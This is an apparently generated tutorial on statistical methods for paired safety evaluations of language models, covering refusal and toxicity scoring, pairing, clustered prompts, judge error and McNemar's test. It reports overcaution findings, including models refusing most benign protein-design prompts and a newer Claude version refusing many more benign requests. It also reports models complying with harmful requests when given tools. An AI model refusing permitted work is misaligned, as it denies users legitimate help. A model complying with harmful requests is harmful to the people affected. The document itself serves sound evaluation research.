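# Statistical testing for paired safety evaluations with small samples: rank-biserial effect sizes and non-significant results

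## What a paired safety comparison measures

A paired safety evaluation compares two language models on identical prompts. The two may be rival models or one model before and after a change. The evaluator scores every response for some safety-relevant property, such as whether the model refused the request. The two scores for each prompt form a pair, and the analysis uses the difference within each pair. *SafeStart* (2026), for example, studied a way to reduce the computation large models need by using fewer of their internal sub-networks at a time. The study gave each model the same 472 harmful requests with and without this method, and used a separate set of prompts to check whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

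Many safety evaluations are smaller than that. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report that safety datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut the set further, sometimes to 40 or 50. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. With so few prompts, researchers can miss a real loss of safety or mistake a chance fluctuation for one.

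### Refusal, toxicity and hate scores

The scorer is whatever assigns a score to a response. It may be a person, a classifier (a model trained to label text) or a judge model (a general-purpose language model with grading instructions), and all three make mistakes.

A refusal score records whether the model declined to do what the prompt asked. The scale is often just yes or no, but *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used three ordered grades: full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. One of its partial refusals warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time. A yes-or-no scale has to count such responses as either refusals or compliance. On XSTest's harmless prompts, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% and partially refused another 21.6%, so its refusal rate was either 38% or nearly 60%, depending on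 how partial refusals are counted.

Whether refusing is the safe response depends on the prompt. Refusing a harmful request is safe, but refusing a harmless one denies the user an answer without protecting anyone. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, which Llama 2 treated as a request for illegal drugs. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, because either half alone would reward a useless strategy. A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, as Röttger and colleagues point out, and one that complied with everything would score perfectly on the harmless half. Without a protective instruction, Mistral 7B refused, fully or partly, only 4 of the 250 harmless prompts, but it also complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model tested. A drop in refusals therefore makes a model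 less safe on harmful prompts and more useful on harmless ones, and an average over both kinds can hide either effect.

Toxicity scores rate the text of a response, regardless of the prompt. For years the standard scorer was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It returns a number from 0 to 1, and lower is safer. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) interprets the score as the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They argue that the score reflects the classifier's confidence under an artificial assumption that half of all texts are toxic, and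 that it corresponds neither to severity nor to the share of annotators who would agree that a text is toxic. A response at 0.8 is therefore not twice as toxic as one at 0.4. New evaluations will need another scorer because the service stops after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Toxicity can also be graded on an ordinal scale, where the order of the values has meaning but the distances between them may not. In *CARE* (2026), a judge model rates online comments from 0 (benign language) to 9 (explicit threats or violent hate speech). A 7 is worse than a 5, but the steps from 1 to 2 and from 8 to 9 may differ in size.

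Hate is narrower than toxicity because it requires a certain kind of target. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks or demeans people for who they are, such as for their religion, ethnicity or gender. International human rights law has no universal definition, so scorers use their own. OpenAI's moderation service lists the traits that count, and classifies hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment. It returns both a yes-or-no flag and a confidence between 0 and 1. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which tested models in Singapore's low-resource languages, kept only a yes-or-no label from a judge model and reported the percentage of hateful responses. Lower values are safer on all these scales.

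A refusal rate cannot substitute for a content score, because a model may refuse fewer requests after a change and still produce less harmful text when it does answer, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) observes. It is also easy to forget whether a higher score is better or worse. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes a useful precaution by printing an upward arrow beside its refusal measure and downward arrows beside its measures of harmful output. The web page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer*, a set of 939 prompts that models ought to refuse, codes a harmful response as 1 and then ranks six models by their mean score as if it were accuracy. The ranking therefore puts ChatGLM2 first, with harmful responses to 9.1% of the prompts, and Llama 2 last, with 0.3%.

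### An example with 120 harmful prompts

In this invented example, a developer changes a model and sends the same 120 harmful prompts to the old version (model A) and the new version (model B).

| | B refuses | B complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 88 | 14 | 102 |
| A complies | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 94 | 26 | 120 |

Model A refuses 102 of 120 prompts (85.0%) and model B refuses 94 (78.3%). The difference in refusal rate (B minus A) is −6.7 percentage points, which on harmful prompts is a loss of safety. The two models do the same thing on 100 of the prompts, so the difference on each of those is zero. The whole change comes from the other 20 prompts, called discordant pairs, of which A alone refuses 14 and B alone refuses 6.

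A paired analysis needs each model's score on each prompt, because the two refusal rates alone do not show how many outcomes changed or in which direction. Rates of 85.0% and 78.3% could come from 8 discordant pairs, all of them prompts that B stopped refusing, or from 44, with 26 refusals lost and 18 gained. The first pattern would be much stronger evidence of a consistent loss.

### Why both models get the same prompts

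Prompts differ in how readily models refuse them. Nearly any model will refuse a blunt request for a bomb recipe, but some may answer one presented as part of a story. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same gap on the same exam is better evidence that the students differ.

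The arithmetic behind this is short. Think of each score as the model's general level, plus an amount that belongs to the prompt, plus noise. If the prompt's amount is the same for both models, it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other, and only the gap in level and the noise remain. Real prompts do not affect two models identically, so the cancellation is partial. The general formula allows for that:

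Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the prompts that score high for one model tend to score high for the other. When the models share prompts, the variance of the difference in scores is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is zero if each model gets a separate set of prompts, which leaves only the sum.

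In the example, a refusal counts as 1 and compliance as 0. Model A's variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and model B's is 0.1697. The covariance is the share of prompts that both models refuse minus the product of their refusal rates, or 0.7333 − 0.6658 = 0.0675. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances gives the variance of the difference, 0.1275 + 0.1697 − 0.1350 = 0.1622. Without pairing, it would be 0.2972. Dividing each of these variances by the 120 prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points with pairing and 5.0 without. With separate prompt sets, the developer would need about 220 prompts for each model to reach 3.7 points.

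Wang reports a gain of similar size on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, pairing brings the standard error down from roughly 6 points to 4, and the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction "free", since scores are likely to be positively correlated even across unrelated models. (Miller's worked case, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, puts the saving at a third of the variance. The figures in it, variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24, actually give a half.)

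Pairing gives a smaller standard error when the two models' underlying scores are positively correlated (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026). If a change made a model refuse mostly the prompts it used to answer, and answer those it used to refuse, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, though still correct. Pairing also does not remove the randomness in a model's own output, which can differ between runs on the same prompt.

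### The statistical terms

The developer cares about more than these 120 prompts. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, and the standard error above makes the same assumption. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption being tested, is that the average difference between A and B across that population is zero.

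A p-value measures how well the data fit the null hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. One of those other assumptions is that nobody chose the analysis for the result it gave. The evaluator sets a cut-off in advance, called the significance level, which is usually 0.05. A result is significant when the p-value is at or below it.

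The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the result. Both misreadings are very common, and training only partly prevents them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

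An effect size measures how large a difference is. In the refusal example, it can be the change of −6.7 percentage points. For graded scores, one option is the rank-biserial correlation. It ranks the differences by size and subtracts the decreases' share of the total rank sum from the increases' share, giving a number between −1 and 1. A p-value can't replace an effect size because it depends on both the size of the effect and the precision of the study. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3. The standard errors are 2 and 1, so the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, and only the second result is statistically significant.

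A confidence interval shows both the size of an effect and how precisely it was estimated. The 95% interval contains the values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. In the two imaginary trials, the intervals are about −0.9 to 6.9 and about 1.0 to 5.0. Over many valid uses of the method, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but this is not the probability that one particular interval does.

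Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a true difference of a stated size exists. It is a property of the study's design, set before data are collected, and a common target is 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even at 80% power, two identical studies of a real effect have a 32% chance of producing one significant and one non-significant result. A small safety evaluation may have far less power to detect a change its developers would care about.

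Suppose the test on the 14 and 6 discordant pairs gives a p-value above 0.05. Model B still refused eight fewer of the 120 harmful requests than model A. That difference could be chance, or it could be a real loss of safety that 120 prompts are too few to establish. If the developer wrote that the change had no significant effect on refusals, many readers would take this to mean that B is as safe as A. In surveys of Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues cover, 39% read non-significant test results as "no effect", compared with 13% when the results were presented as confidence intervals.

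## Setting up the pairs: prompts, repeated responses and scorers

The standard error of 3.7 points in the refusal example depends on three assumptions: the 120 prompts are unrelated, one response per prompt fairly represents what each model does, and the scorer labels responses correctly. All three often fail. An evaluator has to deal with these problems while setting up the comparison, because the test returns a p-value even when the pairs are badly built.

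### Related prompts

Benchmark builders often start from a few dozen requests and multiply them, by rewording each one or by filling different words into a template. A model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the next, so the tenth wording adds less information than the first. The design effect is the factor by which this relatedness increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

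Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a group are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to prompts that testers write to provoke harmful output. Take 250 prompts in groups of 10 with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 250 prompts count as about 132. In groups of 25, the design effect would be 3.4 and the same 250 prompts would count as about 74. A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it costs about half the sample in the first case and 70% in the second. (Putting the effective sample size into formulas meant for independent prompts is only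 an approximation.)

The correlation can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results within a rule had an intraclass correlation of about 0.9. The design effect was about 40, which reduced several thousand questions to the equivalent of about 130 independent ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, the confidence interval widened from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and three leading models were no longer statistically distinguishable.

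New sources therefore help more than new variants. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems. The score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates, and 2.7 points with 100 different templates. Pilot data on 15 other questions predicted the ratio almost exactly (3.49, against a measured 3.52), although single predictions missed by up to 16%. An evaluator can therefore estimate how much reusing templates will increase the standard deviation before doing a full run.

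In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is between the differences. If both models find a certain template easy to refuse, subtraction removes that shared effect. Correlation remains if the change affected whole templates at once, for example by making model B answer anything presented as fiction. Miller gives a standard error for this case:

standard error = (1/n) × √[ Σ over groups ( Σ within group (d − d̄) )² ]

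Here n is the number of prompts, d is the difference on one prompt and d̄ is the average difference. The evaluator subtracts the average from every difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If the differences in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up before the squaring and raise the standard error. The size of this effect is hard to guess without calculating it. For the scores of single models, Miller found that a similar correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on one reading test with several questions per passage, but by only 1.10 on another.

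This formula needs a fairly large number of groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals based on the normal approximation, including those with clustered standard errors, fail on small benchmarks with grouped questions. It proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. A simpler remedy is to average the differences within each group and run the test on those averages. This loses some information but doesn't exaggerate the number of independent observations.

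The refusal example treats its 120 prompts as unrelated requests. If they were instead 24 requests in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.3 between the differences for the same request, the design effect would be 2.2. The 120 prompts would then be equivalent to about 55 unrelated ones, and the standard error would be 5.5 points.

The independent unit also depends on the claim. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to prompts about biological research, and estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models. The 95% interval was 15 to 30 with prompts as the independent units, but 6 to 78 with models as the units, because the analysis covered only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's. Prompts are the right unit for comparing two particular models, but a claim about a company or a training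 method needs several models.

### Repeated responses

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same model may therefore refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Wang separates this answer noise from prompt noise, which comes from having tested these prompts and not another equally good set. (Wang's own terms are prediction noise and data noise.) For a paired comparison, the two add up:

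Var(B − A) = variance between prompts in the average difference + average variance of the difference on a fixed prompt

The first term is prompt noise and the second is answer noise. Averaging K responses per prompt from each model divides the second term by K but leaves the first unchanged. Prompt noise exists even for models with no randomness. Wang imagines two models that each give the same answer every time they see a question. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. A different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5.

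Wang measured prompt noise and answer noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from prompt noise was typically less than half of that from answer noise. The ratio was about one sixth when the comparison was on software tasks, between saved versions of models that started from the same point in training. In the software comparisons, averaging 36 responses per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter, which would considerably raise the power of the test.

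These results may not carry over to refusals, because all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness and because the balance between answer noise and prompt noise depends on temperature. On one coding benchmark, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, though total noise was about the same at both. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, at several temperatures. A single response matched the majority verdict of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three responses matched it for 95%.

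The benefit of each additional response falls quickly. Miller gives an example where the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Compared with one response per question, two reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise. At that setting, the model may always refuse a prompt that it would otherwise refuse 60% of the time, and never refuse one that it would otherwise refuse 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this change triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce that variance. If the product runs at a higher temperature, the test also measures behavior that users may never see.

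#### Averaging before testing

Several responses to one prompt are a group of related observations, like several wordings of one request. The evaluator should reduce them to one score per model and prompt before taking the difference between the models. Suppose that model B has stopped refusing three prompts and the evaluator collects five responses to each. The evidence still comes from only three prompts, but counting the responses separately would give 15 changes in the same direction and make it look overwhelming.

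RefusalBench shows how much trial counts and prompt counts can differ. Weidener and colleagues collected five responses per prompt from successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, they counted 112 trials in which only the newer version refused and one in which only the older did. Taking the majority verdict for each prompt left 23 newly refused prompts and no reversals. The conclusion holds here because 23 to 0 is still very lopsided. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, there were three discordant trials in each direction, and none of them changed a majority verdict.

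A majority vote keeps the score yes-or-no, while an average also distinguishes a prompt the model refused three times out of five from one it refused every time. Either is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results and uses the same number of responses for both models. Equal numbers are essential for measures based on the worst response, because the highest score tends to rise with every extra response. The toxicity benchmark RealToxicityPrompts, for example, uses the highest score among 25 responses.

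#### Comparing a model with itself

A self-comparison shows how large a difference noise alone can produce. The evaluator runs one model twice on the same prompts, with the same settings and scorer, and analyses the two runs as if they came from models A and B.

Going by the figures in *The Instability of Safety*, a single response differs from the majority verdict 7.5% of the time on average. At that rate, two runs of the same model should disagree on between 7.5% and about 14% of prompts. With 120 prompts, that is roughly 9 to 17 discordant pairs, compared with 20 in the refusal example. Noise is equally likely to produce the extra refusal in either run, so these pairs would tend to split roughly evenly, but the two runs' refusal rates would still typically differ by about 3 points.

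In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested two small open models on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They ran the full set five times at a temperature of 0.7, both before and after fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Results generally varied more after fine-tuning, enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's conclusion. Given the same prompt asking for insults about Asian students, one fine-tuned model rebuked the user in one response and wrote the insults in another.

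A before-and-after comparison may therefore be noisier than a test of the original model suggests, so the self-comparison is worth running on both versions, preferably with five runs of each rather than two. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the responses to each prompt and averaging those variances, instead of looking only at how the overall score varies between runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

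Repeating the test covers only one source of randomness. Fraser and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with the same data and settings but different random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random choices in training. In the most extreme case, two of the resulting models fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. One copy of model B is enough to test whether that particular model is less safe than A, but a developer who wants to claim that the training method makes models less safe needs several copies, each trained with a different seed, because the seed and the randomness of the responses can produce a gap of 9 points. Since every run uses the same prompts, comparing a model with itself can't show whether a result would hold on different prompts.

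### The scorer

Even when a scorer is equally strict with both models, its errors often don't cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge model, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to grade the same responses from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts.

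The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions, without changing their structure or the judge's role, moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, so the gap between the two models was 10.1 points under one version and 32.3 under another. Models with closer rates could change order. GLM-5 was 2.1 points more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one set of instructions and 1.8 points less harmful with another. The rankings agreed well, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical order). The safest and least safe models kept their places, and most swaps were in the middle of the ranking. Two versions of one model are likely to be as close as the models that swapped.

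Zhang's experiment has no human labels, so it cannot show which instructions were right. But it gives evaluators a reason to settle on the judge model and the exact wording before they see any results, and to check whether the conclusion holds with a few other wordings.

Asking the same judge again adds little information. On a benchmark of answer checking, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one judge were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a judge tends to repeat its own mistakes. Using different judges helps more. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that disagreement between judges was the main source of noise in the safety benchmark AILuminate. Using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the standard error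 by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings with eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only a further 5%.

#### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Human labels make it possible to correct for a judge's errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relationship:

judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

For refusals, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as refusals. Evaluators estimate both from a small set of responses that people have also labelled. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, the measured difference in refusal rates equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% would measure a true drop of 10 percentage points as a drop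 of 8.

The error rates may differ between the models, however, especially if the change affected how model B phrases its refusals. In both of the following invented cases, the judge mislabels 10% of compliant responses as refusals:

| | True refusal rate, A and B | Share of real refusals recognised, A and B | Judged refusal rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses less | 80%, 70% | 90%, 90% | 74%, 66% |
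| B refuses as often, in less familiar words | 80%, 80% | 90%, 80% | 74%, 66% |

The judged rates are the same in both cases, but only the first involves a loss of safety. The human-labelled set therefore needs responses from both models, ideally read by people who don't know which model wrote each one.

The estimated error rates are uncertain too. With 50 human-labelled refusals, a true positive rate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points. Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty in their test, which they designed to certify that a single model's failure rate is below a limit. They show that a test with a judge has more power than one based on the human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. An evaluation with 120 prompts and one pair of responses per prompt has only 240 responses to label, so it may be simpler for people to read them all.

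#### Toxicity scores and changing classifiers

Another problem is that most toxicity and hate scores may be close to zero. The average can then depend on a handful of bad responses, while most of the differences are too small for a reader to notice, such as a change from 0.02 to 0.03. The evaluator should decide in advance whether to analyse the raw scores or only whether each response crosses a threshold, and how small a difference to treat as zero. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean the model refused. Fraser and colleagues found a refusal that scored 0.548 on Perspective API because it called the user xenophobic, and a response that scored only 0.040 even though it complied with a request for insults.

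Perspective API can also score the same text differently over time, because Jigsaw updates the classifier, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Of the roughly 99,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 counted as toxic in the data published in 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023. They also rescored stored responses from the 37 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that was less than a year old. The share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking and moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd.

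A developer who scored model A last year and model B today could mistake an update to the scorer for an improvement in safety. The same frozen version of the scorer must rate both models' responses, preferably in a single batch and in random order. The evaluator should keep all the responses and record the scorer's version, settings and date, so that others can rescore them. If A's old responses no longer exist, the only safe course is to generate new ones.

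Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 will make this kind of rescoring impossible, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Old scores will not be comparable with those of a replacement. *Whispering Experts* (2024) tested open classifiers as substitutes, and the closest match had an agreement of only 0.66 with Perspective, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but recommend them only for historical comparison. For new work, they advise human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose exact version anyone can download. A commercial service may have the same weakness as Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation tool is available under a "latest" label, and that the model it refers to can change.

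Evaluators should also check how much of each response the scorer processes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. Two responses with the same first 501 characters would have received the same score, even if the rest differed.

### Prompts that nearly every model refuses

Only discordant pairs, those with different scores, can show a change. A saturated benchmark, where both models refuse almost every prompt, has few of them. If each model refuses at least 118 of 120 prompts, for example, at most four pairs can be discordant.

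Refusal benchmarks are often saturated. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines several datasets. On three of its four sets of harmful prompts, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, was the only set that still separated the models.

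A different weakness of HarmBench is that its score combines several kinds of behaviour. About a quarter of its prompts ask for copyrighted text, and success on these may depend on what a model has memorised as well as how readily it refuses. Stewart and colleagues found that separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer context and copyright requests predicted the results better than any single refusal ability did. In Zhang's experiment, the judge's instructions affected the copyright prompts by far the most, changing their measured rate of harmful responses by 39.6 points. A change in the overall HarmBench score could therefore come mainly from the copyright prompts, so the evaluator should report the three types separately. Such mixtures are one reason why benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same two models.

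Repeated responses can uncover some hidden variation. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), several models showed no failures on a large majority of prompts when the test used few responses per prompt. A prompt that a model answers once in 20 attempts will usually look safe in a single attempt. The evaluator can instead look for harder prompts, but should not pick those that model A answered and then reuse A's responses in the comparison. Some of those answers were due to chance, so model B would look safer even if the two models were equally safe. Choosing prompts with a third model, or with a separate trial run whose responses the evaluator discards, avoids this bias.

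A model may also have a high refusal rate because it refuses indiscriminately. RefusalBench has 47 sets of three closely matched prompts about protein design, whose targets are benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for both legitimate research and harm). Weidener and colleagues calculate Youden's J by subtracting the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on dual-use prompts. J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, 94.6%, but a J of only 0.038, because it refused nearly everything. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate (46.3%) and first by J (0.787).

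The comparison of Claude Opus versions has both problems. Versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all refused 100% of the dual-use prompts, so those prompts could not show any improvement. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% in version 4.6 to 76.6% in version 4.7. This raised the overall refusal rate from 75.0% to 90.9%, which looks like a safety gain if higher is better, but J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

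J also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct even though these prompts describe legitimate research. When Weidener and colleagues replaced them with 15 plainly harmful requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922. The comparison also needs a separate set of pairs with harmless prompts, whichever harmful prompts an evaluator chooses.

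## Choosing and running the test

The choice of test depends on the kind of score and what the evaluator wants to know. Refusal scores are usually yes or no, and McNemar's test compares them by counting the discordant pairs in each direction. For toxicity or hate scores with many possible values, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account how much each prompt's score changed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, similarly uses an exact McNemar test for right-or-wrong answers and a paired t-test, which concerns the average difference, for continuous translation scores.

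### McNemar's test for refusals

In the refusal example, model A alone refused 14 of the 120 prompts and model B alone refused 6. The test leaves out the other 100 prompts, which either both versions refused or neither did. If the change made no difference to how often the model refuses, each of the 20 remaining prompts is as likely to be a lost refusal as a gained one. The p-value is therefore the probability that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6.

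Twenty tosses can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely orders. Of these, 60,460 contain six heads or fewer, a probability of 0.0577. Six tails or fewer is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.115. The general formula is:

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, s)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of discordant pairs, s is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the two counts are equal, p is 1.

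The net loss of eight refusals is therefore not significant at the 0.05 level. If one of the gains had been a loss, the split would have been 15 to 5 and the result significant (p = 0.041). The p-value also depends heavily on the number of discordant pairs. The same two refusal rates would give p = 0.008 with 8 losses and no gains, and p = 0.29 with 26 losses and 18 gains.

#### Exact, mid-p and one-sided versions

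The exact test is stricter than its 0.05 level suggests because counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. With 10 discordant pairs, a split of 8 to 2 gives p = 0.109 and a split of 9 to 1 gives p = 0.021, and no split gives a p-value between these. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis at 0.05 would therefore raise a false alarm only 2.1% of the time. The mid-p version is less strict because it subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. In the refusal example, a fair coin gives exactly six heads with probability 0.037, so the mid-p value is 0.115 − 0.037 = 0.078.

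Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rates of five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5% and peaked just below 5%, although the test isn't guaranteed to stay under that level. McNemar's original version, which uses a normal approximation, exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%.

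The exact test's strictness reduces its power. It needed 49 pairs on average to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, compared with 43 for the mid-p test. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test, or the version with a "continuity correction" that approximates it. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, notes that analysts often prefer mid-p in small and moderate samples. The exact test is still defensible where a guaranteed limit on false alarms matters most. But for an evaluator looking for a loss of safety, missing one is usually worse than a false alarm, which favors mid-p.

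The test can also be one-sided, looking only for a change for the worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided exact test of whether an optimized model is less accurate than the original. It separates the probability that the two models' scores differ from the probability that, when they differ, the new model's score is the worse one. In the refusal example, the estimates are 20/120 (16.7%) and 14/20 (70%). The new model is worse exactly when the second probability is above one half, so the test is an ordinary binomial test of whether that probability exceeds one half.

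The one-sided exact p-value for the refusal example is 0.058. Using mid-p as well lowers it to 0.039. The same 20 pairs can produce p-values of 0.115, 0.078, 0.058 or 0.039, and only the last is significant, so the evaluator has to choose the version of the test before seeing the counts. A one-sided test is reasonable if an increase in refusals would lead to the same decision as no change, but it cannot detect that increase.

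#### Refusals with and without tools

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) reports a much larger comparison. Eleven models received harmful requests accompanied by images, once without tools and once with tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. The three benchmarks contained 1,680, 2,241 and 4,016 requests. In all 33 comparisons, the model refused more requests only without tools than only with them, and McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.05.

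| Model and benchmark | Refused only without tools | Refused only with tools | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, VLSBench | 171 | 60 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| GPT-5.4, MM-SafetyBench | 113 | 71 | 0.002 |
| Kimi K2.5, VLSBench | 236 | 192 | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.5 had the weakest result of the 33. Its discordant pairs split 55% to 45%, much more evenly than the 70% to 30% in the refusal example. The result was still significant because there were 428 discordant pairs instead of 20.

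A reader should check discordant counts against the published rates. If both come from the same complete set of pairs, the difference between the refusal rates must equal the difference between the two discordant counts, divided by the number of prompts. In the refusal example, (6 − 14)/120 is −6.7 points, which matches the difference between the rates. For Qwen3.5 on MM-SafetyBench, Takehi and colleagues report that the rate of failed refusals rose from 41.1% to 41.5%, or by about 7 requests, but the discordant counts for the same comparison are 191 and 121, which differ by 70. With some 300 discordant pairs, a net change of 7 would be far from significant.

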